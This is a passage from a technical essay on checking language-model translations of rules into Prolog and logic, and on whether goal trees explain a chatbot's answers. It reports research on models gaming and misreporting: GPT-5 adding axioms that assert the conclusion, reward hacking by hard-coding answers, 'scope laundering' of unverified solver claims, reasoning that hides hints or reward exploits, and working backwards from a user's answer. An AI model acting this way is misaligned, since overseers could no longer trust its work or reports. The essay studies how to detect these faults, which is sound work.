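The module is right in two of the five rows. It also correctly rejects couples whose partners were both born later, though the sentence doesn't imply that rule. A more careful module based only on the sentence would prove `might_qualify` and have no rule for rejecting anyone.

### Reading by experts

The most direct check is for someone who knows the subject to read each rule beside its source. In *DeonticBench*, experts used a checklist to verify that each Prolog program encoded every legally relevant condition, preserved the facts of the case without giving away the expected answer, ran without warnings, and produced the known answer. The first item would have caught the missing marriage condition if the reviewer had the full guidance and not just the sentence that the model had.

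Experts find a lot of errors. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 translate 20 traffic rules from German court decisions about solid white lines into Prolog, and judged the results by hand. The model got 12 rules right when given the ordinary wording and 19 worked examples, and 11 when the rules were rewritten in a controlled form of English. It got 15 right with a longer prompt that made it first pick out who does what under which conditions and then describe the driving scene. With the longer prompt, the model got four rules right that it had got wrong with the ordinary wording, and one wrong that it had got right, so the improvement could be chance.

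Many of the errors didn't stop the program from running. One rule mentions a lane for traffic going straight ahead or turning left, and the direct translation joined the two directions with "and". Another forbids drivers to start overtaking if the lane is so narrow that they would have to cross the line. No method got this right, because none of the translations connected the narrowness with the prohibition. Rules about time were also difficult, and the translations tended to turn "stop until the light turns green" into a prohibition with no end. They included many exceptions but didn't always specify which of two conflicting rules takes priority. "Safe distance" became a predicate with no numerical definition, which is faithful to the text but doesn't let the engine determine whether a distance is safe.

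GPT-4.1 is an old model and newer ones should make fewer of these mistakes, but reviewers would still have to agree on what the names in a program mean. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, separates choosing a vocabulary from translating into it. Its example is "Every student passed some exam", which a translator could express with a relation between students and exams, a single property `passed_some_exam`, or a relation that includes grades. All three can be correct, but a program using the second cannot record which exam a student passed.

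The survey therefore recommends that anyone evaluating translations first settle on a fixed vocabulary and write down what each name means. For the library program, an entry might read "`overdue(P, D)`: P has a book that was due D days ago". Reviewers can also check rules against these definitions.

Expert translations aren't always right either. FOLIO, a collection of human-written logic problems, comes with translations by experts. Brunello and colleagues report that a later check of part of it found a high rate of ambiguous and incorrect translations, enough to distort the scores of models tested on it. Having two people translate or review the important rules separately would catch some of these errors.

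### Tests with known answers

Tests need less of an expert's time, because the developer can run them again whenever a rule changes. *DeonticBench* keeps a generated program only if it runs without errors and its answer matches the known one.

The known answers have to come from a source other than the passage that the model translated. Gann and Gertz's example user answers the two questions exactly as Rosa did, and the benchmark's correct answer is yes, so the allowance module passes this test. The benchmark treats the passage as the whole law, which is reasonable for measuring how well a system reads a passage but not for advising Rosa. Tests for advising her should come from past decisions of the tax office, or from cases that an adviser makes up using the full guidance.

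A sensible minimum for a rule with n conditions is n + 1 test cases: one in which all the conditions hold, and one for each condition in which only that condition fails. Numerical limits need a case on each side. For example, testing books 30 and 31 days overdue shows whether the model wrote `>=` where the policy has "more than 30 days".

Even a long run of correct answers doesn't show that the rules are right. Brunello and colleagues point out that wrong formulas can produce a right conclusion, and that a wrong conclusion doesn't reveal which formula is at fault. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for a more worrying problem, in which a model distorts the translation to make a proof possible. They asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate 303 logic problems into Lean and prove them. When a model did both in one pass, the researchers found no systematic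 cheating, and the models usually reported failure if they couldn't find a proof.

The results were worse when the model translated first and then had to write a proof without changing the translation. GPT-5 added its own axioms in 107 cases over three runs, and more than half of these axioms stated the conclusion. Lean accepts such a proof, but the change is easy to detect by comparing the axioms before and after. A Prolog developer can make the same check by saving the program before the query runs and rejecting any tree that uses a statement missing from the saved copy.

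DeepSeek-R1's errors were harder to detect because they were in the translation. In one problem, it translated a premise about the place where somebody won as a premise about the event, which made the premise identical to the conclusion. It wrote in its reasoning that this reading would make the theorem trivial, but used it anyway. In another problem, it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and a second language model acting as judge didn't detect the error.

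Kim and colleagues also asked the models to prove each conclusion and, separately, its opposite. If both proofs succeed, either the two translations differ or the premises contradict each other. On FOLIO, most cases where both succeeded came from contradictory premises in the dataset, so the test is a good way to find faults in a source text. It wouldn't find the fault in the allowance module, because exactly one of `could_claim` and `can_not_claim` succeeds once the user has answered both questions.

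### Comparing several translations

Without known answers, a developer can have the passage translated several times and compare the results. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents Monty, a tool that does this for statements about Java programs. A language model writes several candidate translations. Monty runs them on generated tests, has a model describe each one in English, and has a model compare the description with the original statement clause by clause. It discards low-scoring candidates. From the rest, it keeps the best one that the Java code satisfies and the best one that fails its tests, since a programmer might have written the statement to describe the code or to catch a bug in it. Monty then looks for a concrete case where the two differ and asks the user about it.

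In one example, the original sentence describes what a list contains after the program inserts an element. The two remaining candidates differ only if the element is null, Java's value for "nothing", so Monty prompts the user to say what should happen in that case. With a fairly small model, 91.6% of Monty's translations were correct on one dataset, up from 75% for the model alone, and 85% were correct on another, up from 64%. In these tests, a program that knew the correct translation answered the questions in place of a user. Real users may not do as well because they sometimes misread questions.

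Questions like these would suit written policies, because the person answering doesn't need to know Prolog. Suppose one translation of the allowance guidance requires marriage and another doesn't. The system could ask a question that any tax adviser could answer, such as "Rosa and Tom live together but are not married, and Tom was born in 1934. Can they claim?"

Agreement between the translations is weaker evidence than disagreement. Brunello and colleagues cite findings that models from different families make different errors, so using several models is a better test than asking one model five times. But all of them would miss the marriage condition if they received only the sentence.

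Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, compare the model's translation of a sentence with the sentence's possible readings, which they derive from a large hand-written grammar of English rather than a language model. "Every student read a book", for instance, has one reading in which all the students read the same book and another in which they may have read different books. A solver then tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of the readings. The tool certifies the formula if it is, rejects it if a complete search finds no match, and otherwise abstains.

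Clark and Katz tested this on 2,000 long sentences, each paired with a formula. Half of the formulas contained one planted error. Their tool judged all 2,000 correctly. Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, accepted almost all of the correct formulas but caught only half of the wrong ones. Larger models would presumably do better.

When Clark and Katz required the grammar-based check to certify the translation of every sentence in a problem, all the system's answers were right, but it answered only 25.5% of the questions in ProofWriter, 70.2% in RuleTaker and 56.7% in PrOntoQA. All three are synthetic benchmarks with simple sentences, so coverage of real statutes would probably be lower. The check also certifies some readings that speakers wouldn't normally intend, such as "no A is P" for "some A is not P". Since the grammar works on one sentence at a time, it couldn't supply a condition from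 a heading.

### The round trip

The round trip needs neither known answers nor a grammar. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, give the most detailed account of it for legal rules. Their procedure has six steps:

1. A language model translates the rule x into a formula y₁.
2. In a separate call, the model translates y₁ back into English, giving x′.
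3. In a third call, the model translates x′ into a formula y₂ without seeing x or y₁.
4. A solver looks for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes.
5. If the formulas differ, a model compares x with y₁, then y₁ with x′, then x′ with y₂, and names the first step at which the meaning changed.
6. The model repairs that step and redoes the later ones, and the solver tests again. This happens up to three times.

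Suppose the library's policy is to suspend members with a book more than 30 days overdue, unless they are housebound. Step 1 produces a correct formula:

∀p ∀d ((member(p) ∧ overdue(p, d) ∧ d > 30 ∧ ¬housebound(p)) → suspended(p))

In step 2, the model writes "30 days or more" by mistake, so y₂ contains d ≥ 30. The solver reports that the formulas differ for a member with a book exactly 30 days overdue. The diagnosis should then identify step 2 as the source of the error, and the model rewrites only the English description and the second formula.

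Amrollahi and colleagues tested the method on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Every prompt contained a fixed vocabulary for the subject. The table gives the share of rules for which the two formulas were equivalent, with the same model doing the translation, diagnosis and repair:

| Rules | Model | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
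| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% |

GPT-5.2 would have done slightly better by restarting from step 1 each time (84.7% and 85.5%), because its diagnoses were poor. It placed the fault in step 1 in 83% of the traffic diagnoses and 97% of the wildlife ones. This was mostly due to the prompt, which instructed the model to check the steps in order and stop at the first fault. When Claude diagnosed GPT-5.2's translations instead, agreement rose to 90.7% and 94.7%.

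No repair method managed to fix 26 of the rules. Amrollahi and colleagues found four patterns among them:

- The vocabulary lacked a term that the rule needed, so the two formulas used different substitutes.
- The rule had nested conditions, and the two formulas arranged "and" and "or" differently.
- The rule had an exception, which the English description turned into a positive statement, and the second formula then had the opposite meaning.
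- A numerical limit depended on something else, and the translation dropped the dependence. A library would have this problem if it allowed 30 days for books but 7 for films.

Two of these, exceptions and the choice between "and" and "or", also caused problems in Zin and colleagues' traffic rules, although the models here were much newer.

#### Why an omission passes

Now suppose that step 1 leaves out the exception for housebound members. Step 2 describes the formula accurately: "A member with a book more than 30 days overdue is suspended." Step 3 translates that sentence correctly and produces the same formula. The solver finds no difference, so the rule passes the check without its exception.

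This isn't an unlucky coincidence. The second formula depends on the source only through the first one:

y₂ = T₃(T₂(y₁)), where T₂ and T₃ are the translations in steps 2 and 3.

If T₂ and T₃ preserve meaning, y₂ is equivalent to y₁ even if y₁ badly misrepresents the rule. The equivalence test therefore mainly tests the last two steps. Better models would make those steps more reliable, so an error in the first step would be more likely to pass the test.

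Clark and Katz's experiments support this. They took correct formulas, planted one error in each, and checked them by translating them to English and back. This check rejected only 22% of the faulty formulas on ProofWriter and 16% on PrOntoQA. On their own long sentences, it rejected nearly all the faulty formulas but also 99% of the correct ones, presumably because the small models they used couldn't reproduce long formulas accurately.

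The test is still somewhat informative, probably because a rule that is hard to translate the first time is also hard to translate the second time. Amrollahi and colleagues had a separate model compare the original rule with the English description, and counted the rule as having drifted if the model classed the two texts as unrelated or contradictory. About 16% of the rules that passed had drifted, compared with 29% of those that failed. The same figures are somewhat reassuring about repair, which could in theory produce agreement without accuracy. In the four configurations in the table, repair raised the number of passing rules from 258 to 378, and 15% of the passing rules had drifted both before and after.

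This measure is noisy because the model it uses isn't trained on legal text. One of the researchers also read 25 of Claude's translations without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor fault. Of the 11 that failed, 8 were faithful and 3 had minor faults. So most of the failures in this small sample were false alarms, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

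The English description may be the most useful product of the round trip for a developer. A librarian who reads it next to the policy can easily see the missing exception without understanding the formula. This comparison catches errors that the solver can't, although step 2 may hide an error by describing what the rule should have been. Templates, where they exist, avoid that risk.

### What changes under negation as failure

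Reading by experts, test cases and questions about concrete cases all work for Prolog as they stand. The round trip and the grammar-based check, as their developers tested them, use ordinary first-order logic, in which nothing follows from a failed search. Their equivalence tests can give the wrong result for Prolog. Consider these two formulas:

member(p) ∧ ¬suspended(p) → may_borrow(p)

member(p) ∧ ¬may_borrow(p) → suspended(p)

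In first-order logic they are equivalent. Each is true exactly when every member is suspended or may borrow, and a solver would pass them. As Prolog rules they are:

```
may_borrow(P) :- member(P), \+ suspended(P).     % program 1
suspended(P)  :- member(P), \+ may_borrow(P).    % program 2
```

Suppose we add only the fact `member(ana)` to each program. In program 1 the engine finds no proof that Ana is suspended, so she may borrow. In program 2 it finds no proof that she may borrow, so she is suspended.

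Omissions are also more dangerous in Prolog than in first-order logic, where leaving out a premise can only remove conclusions. In the SymBa example, a missing 30-day rule can let Ben borrow. SWI-Prolog's unknown-procedure error would normally prevent this, but the translation prompt in *PrologMCP* instructs the model to avoid such errors by declaring every predicate that occurs only under `\+` and has no facts or rules. That is reasonable for puzzles that include all the relevant information. For a library policy, however, the error is a useful warning, and someone should confirm that each of these predicates really has no rule in the policy.

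A first-order solver would distinguish "you can claim if" from "you can claim if and only if", so it could flag the rule that the model added in the allowance example. But if the developer deletes that rule, `could_claim` still fails for the married couple who claim Marriage Allowance. A system that treats a failed query as "no", as the *PrologMCP* prompt does, would still give them the wrong "no". It would have to report "not proved" instead.

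One remedy is to give the solver the Clark completion of each program, in which every "if" becomes "if and only if". The two library programs then differ, because nobody is suspended under the first and nobody may borrow under the second. The solver has to compare all the rules for a predicate together, since another rule for suspension would change its definition. Amrollahi and colleagues translate each rule in isolation, so their procedure would need changing. Circular rules would need separate treatment, because the completion doesn't always settle what follows from them. A simpler method is to run both programs on the same invented records, covering every combination of conditions and values on both sides of each limit, and compare the answers.

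The English description should also follow the completed version. For the allowance module, it would read: "A couple can claim if neither partner claims Marriage Allowance and one of them was born before 6 April 1935. No other couple can claim." A tax adviser might read the original rule without objecting, but would probably object to both of these sentences.

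## Finding out whether the tree explains the model's answer

A goal tree can be a good reason to believe an answer even if the model didn't use it to produce that answer. Suppose Ben asks the library's chatbot whether he can borrow a book, and mentions that another book he has is over six weeks overdue. The engine proves `not may_borrow(ben)` and passes the result to the language model, which writes that Ben can't borrow. The model may have relied on that result, but its prompt also contained Ben's message and perhaps the lending policy, so it might have written the same sentence if the engine had never run.

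There are three separate questions here:

- Does the program entail the goal?
- Did the engine's result determine the response?
- Why did the model write this translation, or this response?

A valid tree shows only that the program entails the goal. How much it helps explain the model's answer depends on how the developer connected the engine to the model.

| Arrangement | Did the engine's result determine the response? | What the tree leaves unexplained |
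|---|---|---|
| Gathering context | Perhaps: the model saw the result but could have ignored it | Why the model wrote that query and that response |
| Checking | No: the model wrote the response first, and the engine determines only the verdict beside it | Why the model made those claims |
| Translating | Yes, if a template prints the engine's result | Why the model wrote that query or program |
| Filling gaps | Yes, if a template prints the engine's result | Why the model supplied those rules and facts, which are now part of the tree |

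A developer can test most of what stands in the middle column without looking inside the model. The last column is much harder.

### Take the tree from the engine's log

The tree shown to the user should come from the engine's log, never from the model's text, because a language model can write text that looks exactly like a goal tree or report a solver's result when no solver ran.

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen et al., 2026) measured how often models do something like this with contracts. Each of the 610 test cases pairs a clause from a real non-disclosure agreement with a claim about it. The task is to decide whether the clause entails the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open (neutral). The labels follow strict logic, which is narrower than a lawyer's reading. For example, one clause allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose it was disclosed for, and the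 claim is that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. The correct label is neutral because the agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure.

Five models translated the clauses and claims into first-order logic. For one set of results, the researchers ran the translations through Z3, a solver that looks for a situation in which a set of formulas is true. (Z3 is not a backward chainer and produces no goal tree.) For another, they prompted the same model to classify the pair by running the solver on the formulas, and recorded the classification that the model reported. They also had each model classify the pairs without any formulas. The accuracy was as follows:

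| Model | No formulas | Model's own reasoning over the formulas | Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Accuracy alone favors dropping the solver, but part of its shortfall is due to broken code. Even after three rounds of repair, 28.7% of Llama's programs and 23.6% of DeepSeek's were unusable. Claude had no unusable programs, but its row is harder to interpret. The paper's breakdown of its wrong classifications adds up to about 12% of cases with Z3 and about 20% without it, which would put the solver ahead.

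More importantly, regardless of which method was more accurate, models often reported an entailment or a contradiction as the outcome of formal reasoning when Z3, given the formulas, returned neutral. Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen, though excluding cases with unusable code lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6%. Some of these answers were probably right about the contract, but a lawyer who accepted one thinking a solver had confirmed it would be relying on the model's unaided judgement.

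Ordinary software can prevent this. The interface prints the verdict and the tree from the log, and shows neither if the log has no run for the question.

Wang and colleagues also found that models invented axioms, a fault the log doesn't help detect. For a clause requiring either party to return all materials on request, the model's translation added permissions, further duties to return things, and clauses that survive the end of the contract. A solver treats all of these as premises. Finding them requires comparing the translation with the source text, as with the allowance module.

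*Know Your Limits* cites the ProSLM paper among the work showing that language models' formal translations are often incomplete or inconsistent. Leilani Gilpin co-wrote both papers.

### Change a leaf and rerun

A tree can come straight from the log and still be worthless as an explanation. Suppose a model works out the answer to a question in its reasoning and then writes this program:

```
answer(42).
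```

If a program states `answer(42)` as a fact, the query `answer(X)` can return 42 with a goal tree that has only that fact as a node. The tree is valid, and its only premise is true if 42 is the right answer, but it contains no reason for the answer.

Models do write such programs. Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025), in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, print one for a problem about Louise, who needs 60 cakes. She has already baked half of them. Today she bakes half of what is left, and tomorrow a third of what is left then. How many will she still need? The model solved this correctly in prose, in seven steps, and then wrote:

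```
solve(C) :- C = 10.
```

A program that does the work might look like this:

```
total(60).
left_now(L)      :- total(T),      L is T - T/2.
left_today(L)    :- left_now(N),   L is N - N/2.
left_tomorrow(L) :- left_today(D), L is D - D/3.
```

Changing a fact and running the query again distinguishes the two programs. If Louise needs 120 cakes instead, the second program correctly returns 20. The first has no fact to change and always returns 10. The same test catches a less obvious case, `solve(C) :- total(_), C = 10.`, whose tree has the total as a leaf although the answer doesn't depend on it.

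The developer has to choose a change that should affect the answer, unlike moving Ben's book from 45 to 40 days overdue. The developer also has to compare the new answer with the right one, because the answer can change and still be wrong. For example, if the condition were `total(60)` instead of `total(_)`, the query would fail for 120 cakes.

#### Where trained models do their reasoning

Louise's program came from a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, which Mellgren and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning to solve school mathematics problems with Prolog. They compared several prompts and several ways of rewarding the model. They checked whether each program was correct and whether it had structure, meaning at least one predicate besides `solve` and at least one arithmetic constraint.

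The most accurate version got 89.87% of the problems right, but only 1.60% of its programs passed the check for structure. It reasoned in prose and used Prolog mostly to output the result. Mellgren and colleagues call this reward hacking. The model got the full reward for a correct answer whether the program had computed the answer or just printed it.

A program outside the 1.60% can still calculate the answer rather than simply state it. In another printed example, one line contains the whole calculation, 36 − (0.25 × 36 + 0.50 × 36). This program fails the check because it has no second predicate, but Prolog does the arithmetic. A reader can see how the number is calculated, but not that 36 is the number of Michael's pets.

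The paper concludes that developers have to trade accuracy against auditability. When the prompt made the model write every number in the problem as a named fact, 94.67% of the programs had structure, but accuracy fell to 66.93%. A much better compromise in the results table was a version that had to review its own reasoning and was rewarded for structure and penalized for hard-coded answers. It structured 91.47% of its programs and reached 87.73% accuracy, only two points below the most accurate version, which was unstructured. Both versions were allowed up to 20 tries per problem. With a single try, the structured version got 72.00% right and the unstructured one 85.33%, so the structured version relied much more on retries. Larger models would presumably need fewer retries.

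#### Solving first and programming afterwards

Current reasoning models rarely hard-code their answers, but they usually solve the problem before they write the program. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,000 attempts by three such models at scheduling problems, logic puzzles and a planning task. The models wrote programs in Python or in a language for a solver or planner, but never in Prolog. Although they were instructed to leave the solving to the program, in 85% of cases they tried out values for the unknowns in their reasoning before writing it, often until they had a complete answer.

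Of the 1,791 programs that ran, most recomputed the answer from scratch, but 163 (9%) reused part of the model's reasoning. Of these, 47 just printed the answer, 88 had some of the decisions hard-coded, and 28 did search, but in an order that led them to the answer the model already had. This last approach is easy in Prolog because the order of the clauses decides which solution comes first.

When the model's reasoning reached a wrong answer, all 19 programs hard-coded to print that answer were wrong, but about a third of the 84 independent programs got the problem right. Another 37 of the independent programs gave the same wrong answer as the reasoning, presumably because the model had misunderstood the problem before writing either one, and changing a leaf wouldn't reveal that misunderstanding. When the reasoning was right, every hard-coded program passed, so a developer who checks only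 outputs won't notice the hard-coding.

Amonkar and colleagues also found a good way to prevent inheritance. They replaced the names, times and places in a problem with placeholders such as `Person1` and `T1`, and gave the program the real values only when it ran, so the model couldn't work out the answer and hard-code it. This cut the amount of solving in the models' reasoning by 97% without reducing accuracy. Warning the models not to solve the problem cut it by only about a quarter.

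Placeholders need a problem whose values can be separated from its structure, and the researchers tried them only on scheduling. With placeholders, one of the models also wrote 54% more reasoning per problem. But a lending policy's values can be separated from its structure. If the model translates the policy without seeing anybody's record, it can't adapt a rule to Ben's case, which a gap-filling system like SymBa can do.

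### Reverse the verdict

When the model writes the response itself, it is not enough that the response agrees with the engine, because the model may have reached the same answer from the question and the policy. The developer can find out by reversing the engine's verdict in a test copy of the system. The model gets each question twice, once with a "yes" from the engine and once with a "no", and the developer calculates

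D = P(response is yes | verdict shown is yes) − P(response is yes | verdict shown is no).

D is 1 if the response always follows the verdict and 0 if the verdict makes no difference. In an invented example, the chatbot answers yes to 95 of 100 questions when the verdict is "yes" and to 40 of them when it is "no". D is then 0.55, and the chatbot would tell 40 readers that they can borrow even though the engine's verdict was "no".

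The tree in the prompt has to match the reversed verdict, or the prompt will pair a "yes" with a proof of "no". The easiest way to get a matching tree is to change a record and rerun the engine. If Ben's book is only 20 days overdue, the engine proves `may_borrow(ben)` and returns the tree for that proof. The developer can test the reason the same way by replacing Ben's overdue book with an unpaid fine. The verdict is still no, but the response should now mention the fine. If it mentions an overdue book, the model took the reason from somewhere other than the tree.

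Experiments suggest that many models would do badly. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) tested 12 models on tasks in which the model fills in a structure and then gives a result that follows from it mechanically. In one task, the model marks a chemistry answer by ticking items in a rubric and then adding up their weights. The researchers edited the structure and asked for the result again. On three of the four tasks, the result matched the model's own structure before the edit roughly 20 percentage points more often than it matched the structure both before and after the edit.

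The largest drop was in predicting what a short Python program returns. The biggest model, Qwen3-235B, gave a result that matched its own step-by-step trace in 74% of cases, but it also followed an edited trace in only 16%. It probably worked out the result directly from the code. Models also tended to follow edits that introduced a mistake more often than edits that corrected one, so correcting a chatbot's intermediate steps may not fix its answers.

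Firmer instructions made little consistent difference, but the gap fell below three percentage points in most cases when the model only had to pass the structure to a tool that computed the result. The models tested were older or fairly small and had no extended reasoning, so current ones may well follow an edited structure more often. A developer should run the test on the model that the system will use.

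A model may also disregard a source because it disagrees with it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined the written reasoning of three models that had to stay faithful to a supplied text. On what it calls opposing sources, 65.1% of a Claude Sonnet model's traces argued that the text was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o mostly departed from the text without saying so, and DeepSeek-V3 stayed faithful in 81.3% of cases. A verdict about a library loan is less provocative than misinformation, so models would probably depart from it less often. But a chatbot trained to be helpful could still soften a refusal until it no longer reads like one.

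The engine should also return a clear signal to the model when it has no result. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studies agents that state values their tools never returned, and attributes almost all the variation in its results to whether the tool signals its failure. An engine that runs out of time should therefore return an error message rather than an empty list or a bare `false`.

A model that always follows the engine will also follow it when the engine is wrong, so a high D does not show that the system is good. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) measures this danger with a similar test, in which tools return corrupted numbers and the paper counts how often the final answer adopts them. In the library's case, the model should follow the engine, because the staff are responsible for the rules and the model is not. If a result seems doubtful, the model should flag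 it to a librarian rather than quietly write a different answer.

### Ask the model

None of these tests shows why a model wrote a particular rule, query or sentence. There is also a good deal of evidence that a model's own explanations, whether it gives them when asked or writes them as reasoning before its answer, leave out important causes.

The best-known experiment is by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The six kinds of hint included an expert's supposed opinion and an answer key in the question's metadata. If a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning acknowledged this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. *From Decorative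 to Load-Bearing* cites this work on hints. In another part of the study, models learned during training to exploit flaws in their reward system, and their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models and found higher acknowledgement rates, from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests several reasons: the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Classifying the same responses differently raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. So the exact percentages shouldn't be taken too seriously, but every model sometimes left out the hint that had changed its answer.

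In Young's results, a rough keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. This gap matters particularly for chatbots, because many systems show users only the answer.

Ben might write that a librarian has already told him he can borrow. This remark, much like the hint about an expert's opinion, could lead the model to write a gentler response or to translate his question into a query about something else. A goal tree contains the query and its proof but not Ben's remark.

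Planted hints are artificial, but models also give inconsistent reasons without them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work in which frontier models answered yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?" and gave reasons each time.

A more basic reason for caution is that when a user asks a model to explain an answer, the model computes the explanation separately, with the answer already in its context. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that this second computation need not use whatever led to the answer, and could construct a plausible story from the answer alone. Reading more explanations won't settle whether it did, because a model could use a piece of information in its explanation without naming it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) adds that a model works on many things in parallel but has to write its reasoning one step at a time, so the written reasoning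 typically omits some of the influences on the answer.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to get the answer, but it also cites the opposite case, in which a model keeps writing reasoning long after it has settled on its answer. Models can also learn to report on themselves. In a study described in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), models reported how heavily they had weighed different considerations in a choice. Their reports correlated with the real weights at about 0.5, and at about 0.75 after training on accurate reports, which is respectable but far from a record of the steps the model took.

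### Look inside the model

An explanation of the model's own behaviour would have to describe the computation that produced the text. Researchers who attempt this look for circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a circuit as a part of the network drawn as a graph, where the nodes are components of the model or concepts it represents and the edges are the flow of information between them. A circuit looks a little like a goal tree, but researchers have to discover it by experiment, whereas a logic programming engine can log its steps.

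In the clearest example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). They built a more interpretable copy of the model and used it to graph which internal features led to the answer. They checked graphs of this kind by suppressing features in the real model. The graph showed two parallel paths that together give 95. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other uses only the last digits and what is in effect a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.

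Then they asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, and it is a valid proof that the answer is 95, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. They suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways, and that it learned the explanations by imitating those in its training text.

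A Prolog program for column addition would produce the same proof in the form of a goal tree. The tree would explain the answer if Prolog had done the sum. If Claude had already written the answer, the tree would confirm it but misdescribe how Claude got it.

In another of their examples, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. The model can't compute this cosine. The graph indicates that it worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and then presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers varied the suggested answer, the model's calculation changed to fit it. A model that translates a policy while knowing which answer the user wants could work backwards from that answer in the same way.

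More recent work has found some circuits that are simpler and more general. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B that adds numbers by representing them as positions on circles. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), the mechanism consists of 28 neurons in one layer and handles months, weekdays and hours as well as plain sums. If a model reliably uses a circuit like this, we have reason to trust it with additions that nobody has tested.

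Translating a lending policy is much messier than addition. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model did. Each graph also explains only one piece of output, such as a word, and a Prolog module has hundreds of such pieces. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses circuits to check whether written reasoning matches the model's computation, and notes in its review of earlier methods that tracing a long chain of reasoning in full is resource-intensive.

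Other researchers look for signs of unfaithful reasoning that take less work to find. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) describe in words what happens in each layer, and train a classifier to recognise where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. This method could flag a suspicious translation for review, but it would not explain why the model left out the exception for housebound readers.

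For now, a developer will learn more from experiments on the input. The developer can delete one sentence at a time from the message or the policy and compare the results, repeating each run several times because the model's output may vary anyway. If the model translates Ben's question differently when his remark about the librarian is missing, the remark influenced the translation. This method identifies causes in the text without access to the model's internals, but it doesn't show how the model used them.

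### When the derivation is the explanation

Someone who builds these systems could reply that most of this is irrelevant. If the engine computes the answer and a fixed template prints it, then "Ben may not borrow" appears on the screen because the engine derived it through exactly the steps in the tree. In that case, the tree records how the answer was produced, and nobody needs to study the model's neurons to explain the refusal, because the model's inner workings matter only for the translation.

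The reply is a good one, and it is supported by Somov and colleagues' finding that their models' answers became much more faithful once a tool computed the last step. Faithful Chain-of-Thought uses the same idea, but Young points out that this approach doesn't extend to open-ended questions that nobody can translate into symbols.

Even for the translation, it often doesn't matter why the model wrote it, because people can check whether it is right. A librarian can compare a rule with the policy, and Ben can see whether "May Ben borrow?" is what he meant to ask.

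The reply covers more when the model writes less of the program. If the staff wrote the rules and the model only picks a query from a short list, it covers nearly everything. If the model writes only `answer(42).`, the reply's conditions are still met, because the engine derives the answer and a template prints it. But the "translation" then contains the whole answer, so the reply leaves out the only part that needed explaining. Programs that fix some of the decisions in advance fall in between.

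The model's reasons also matter when nobody reads each translation. A library that handles thousands of questions a week has to rely on the model to translate them the same way regardless of who asks or what answer they want. The developer can borrow the idea of placeholders here. The model translates the policy before anyone asks a question, and a librarian approves the result. When Ben writes in, the model receives his message and the list of permitted queries, but not his record or the engine's verdict. Something he wrote could still lead it to pick the wrong query, but it can't choose one to fit a result it hasn't received.

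## Measuring whether answers become more reliable

A library considering a logic program for its chatbot can test whether the answers improve by running the chatbot with and without the logic engine on past questions with known answers, then counting the mistakes. But adding the engine changes several things at once. The system gains exact inference, a reason to decline some questions (because a program can fail to run), and, if experts wrote the rules, their knowledge. Any of these can raise the score, so a developer who doesn't test them separately may adopt Prolog when something simpler would have worked.

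### Right, wrong and unanswered

Suppose a system gets N questions, answers c of them correctly and w wrongly, and abstains on the other a. A developer should report at least these figures:

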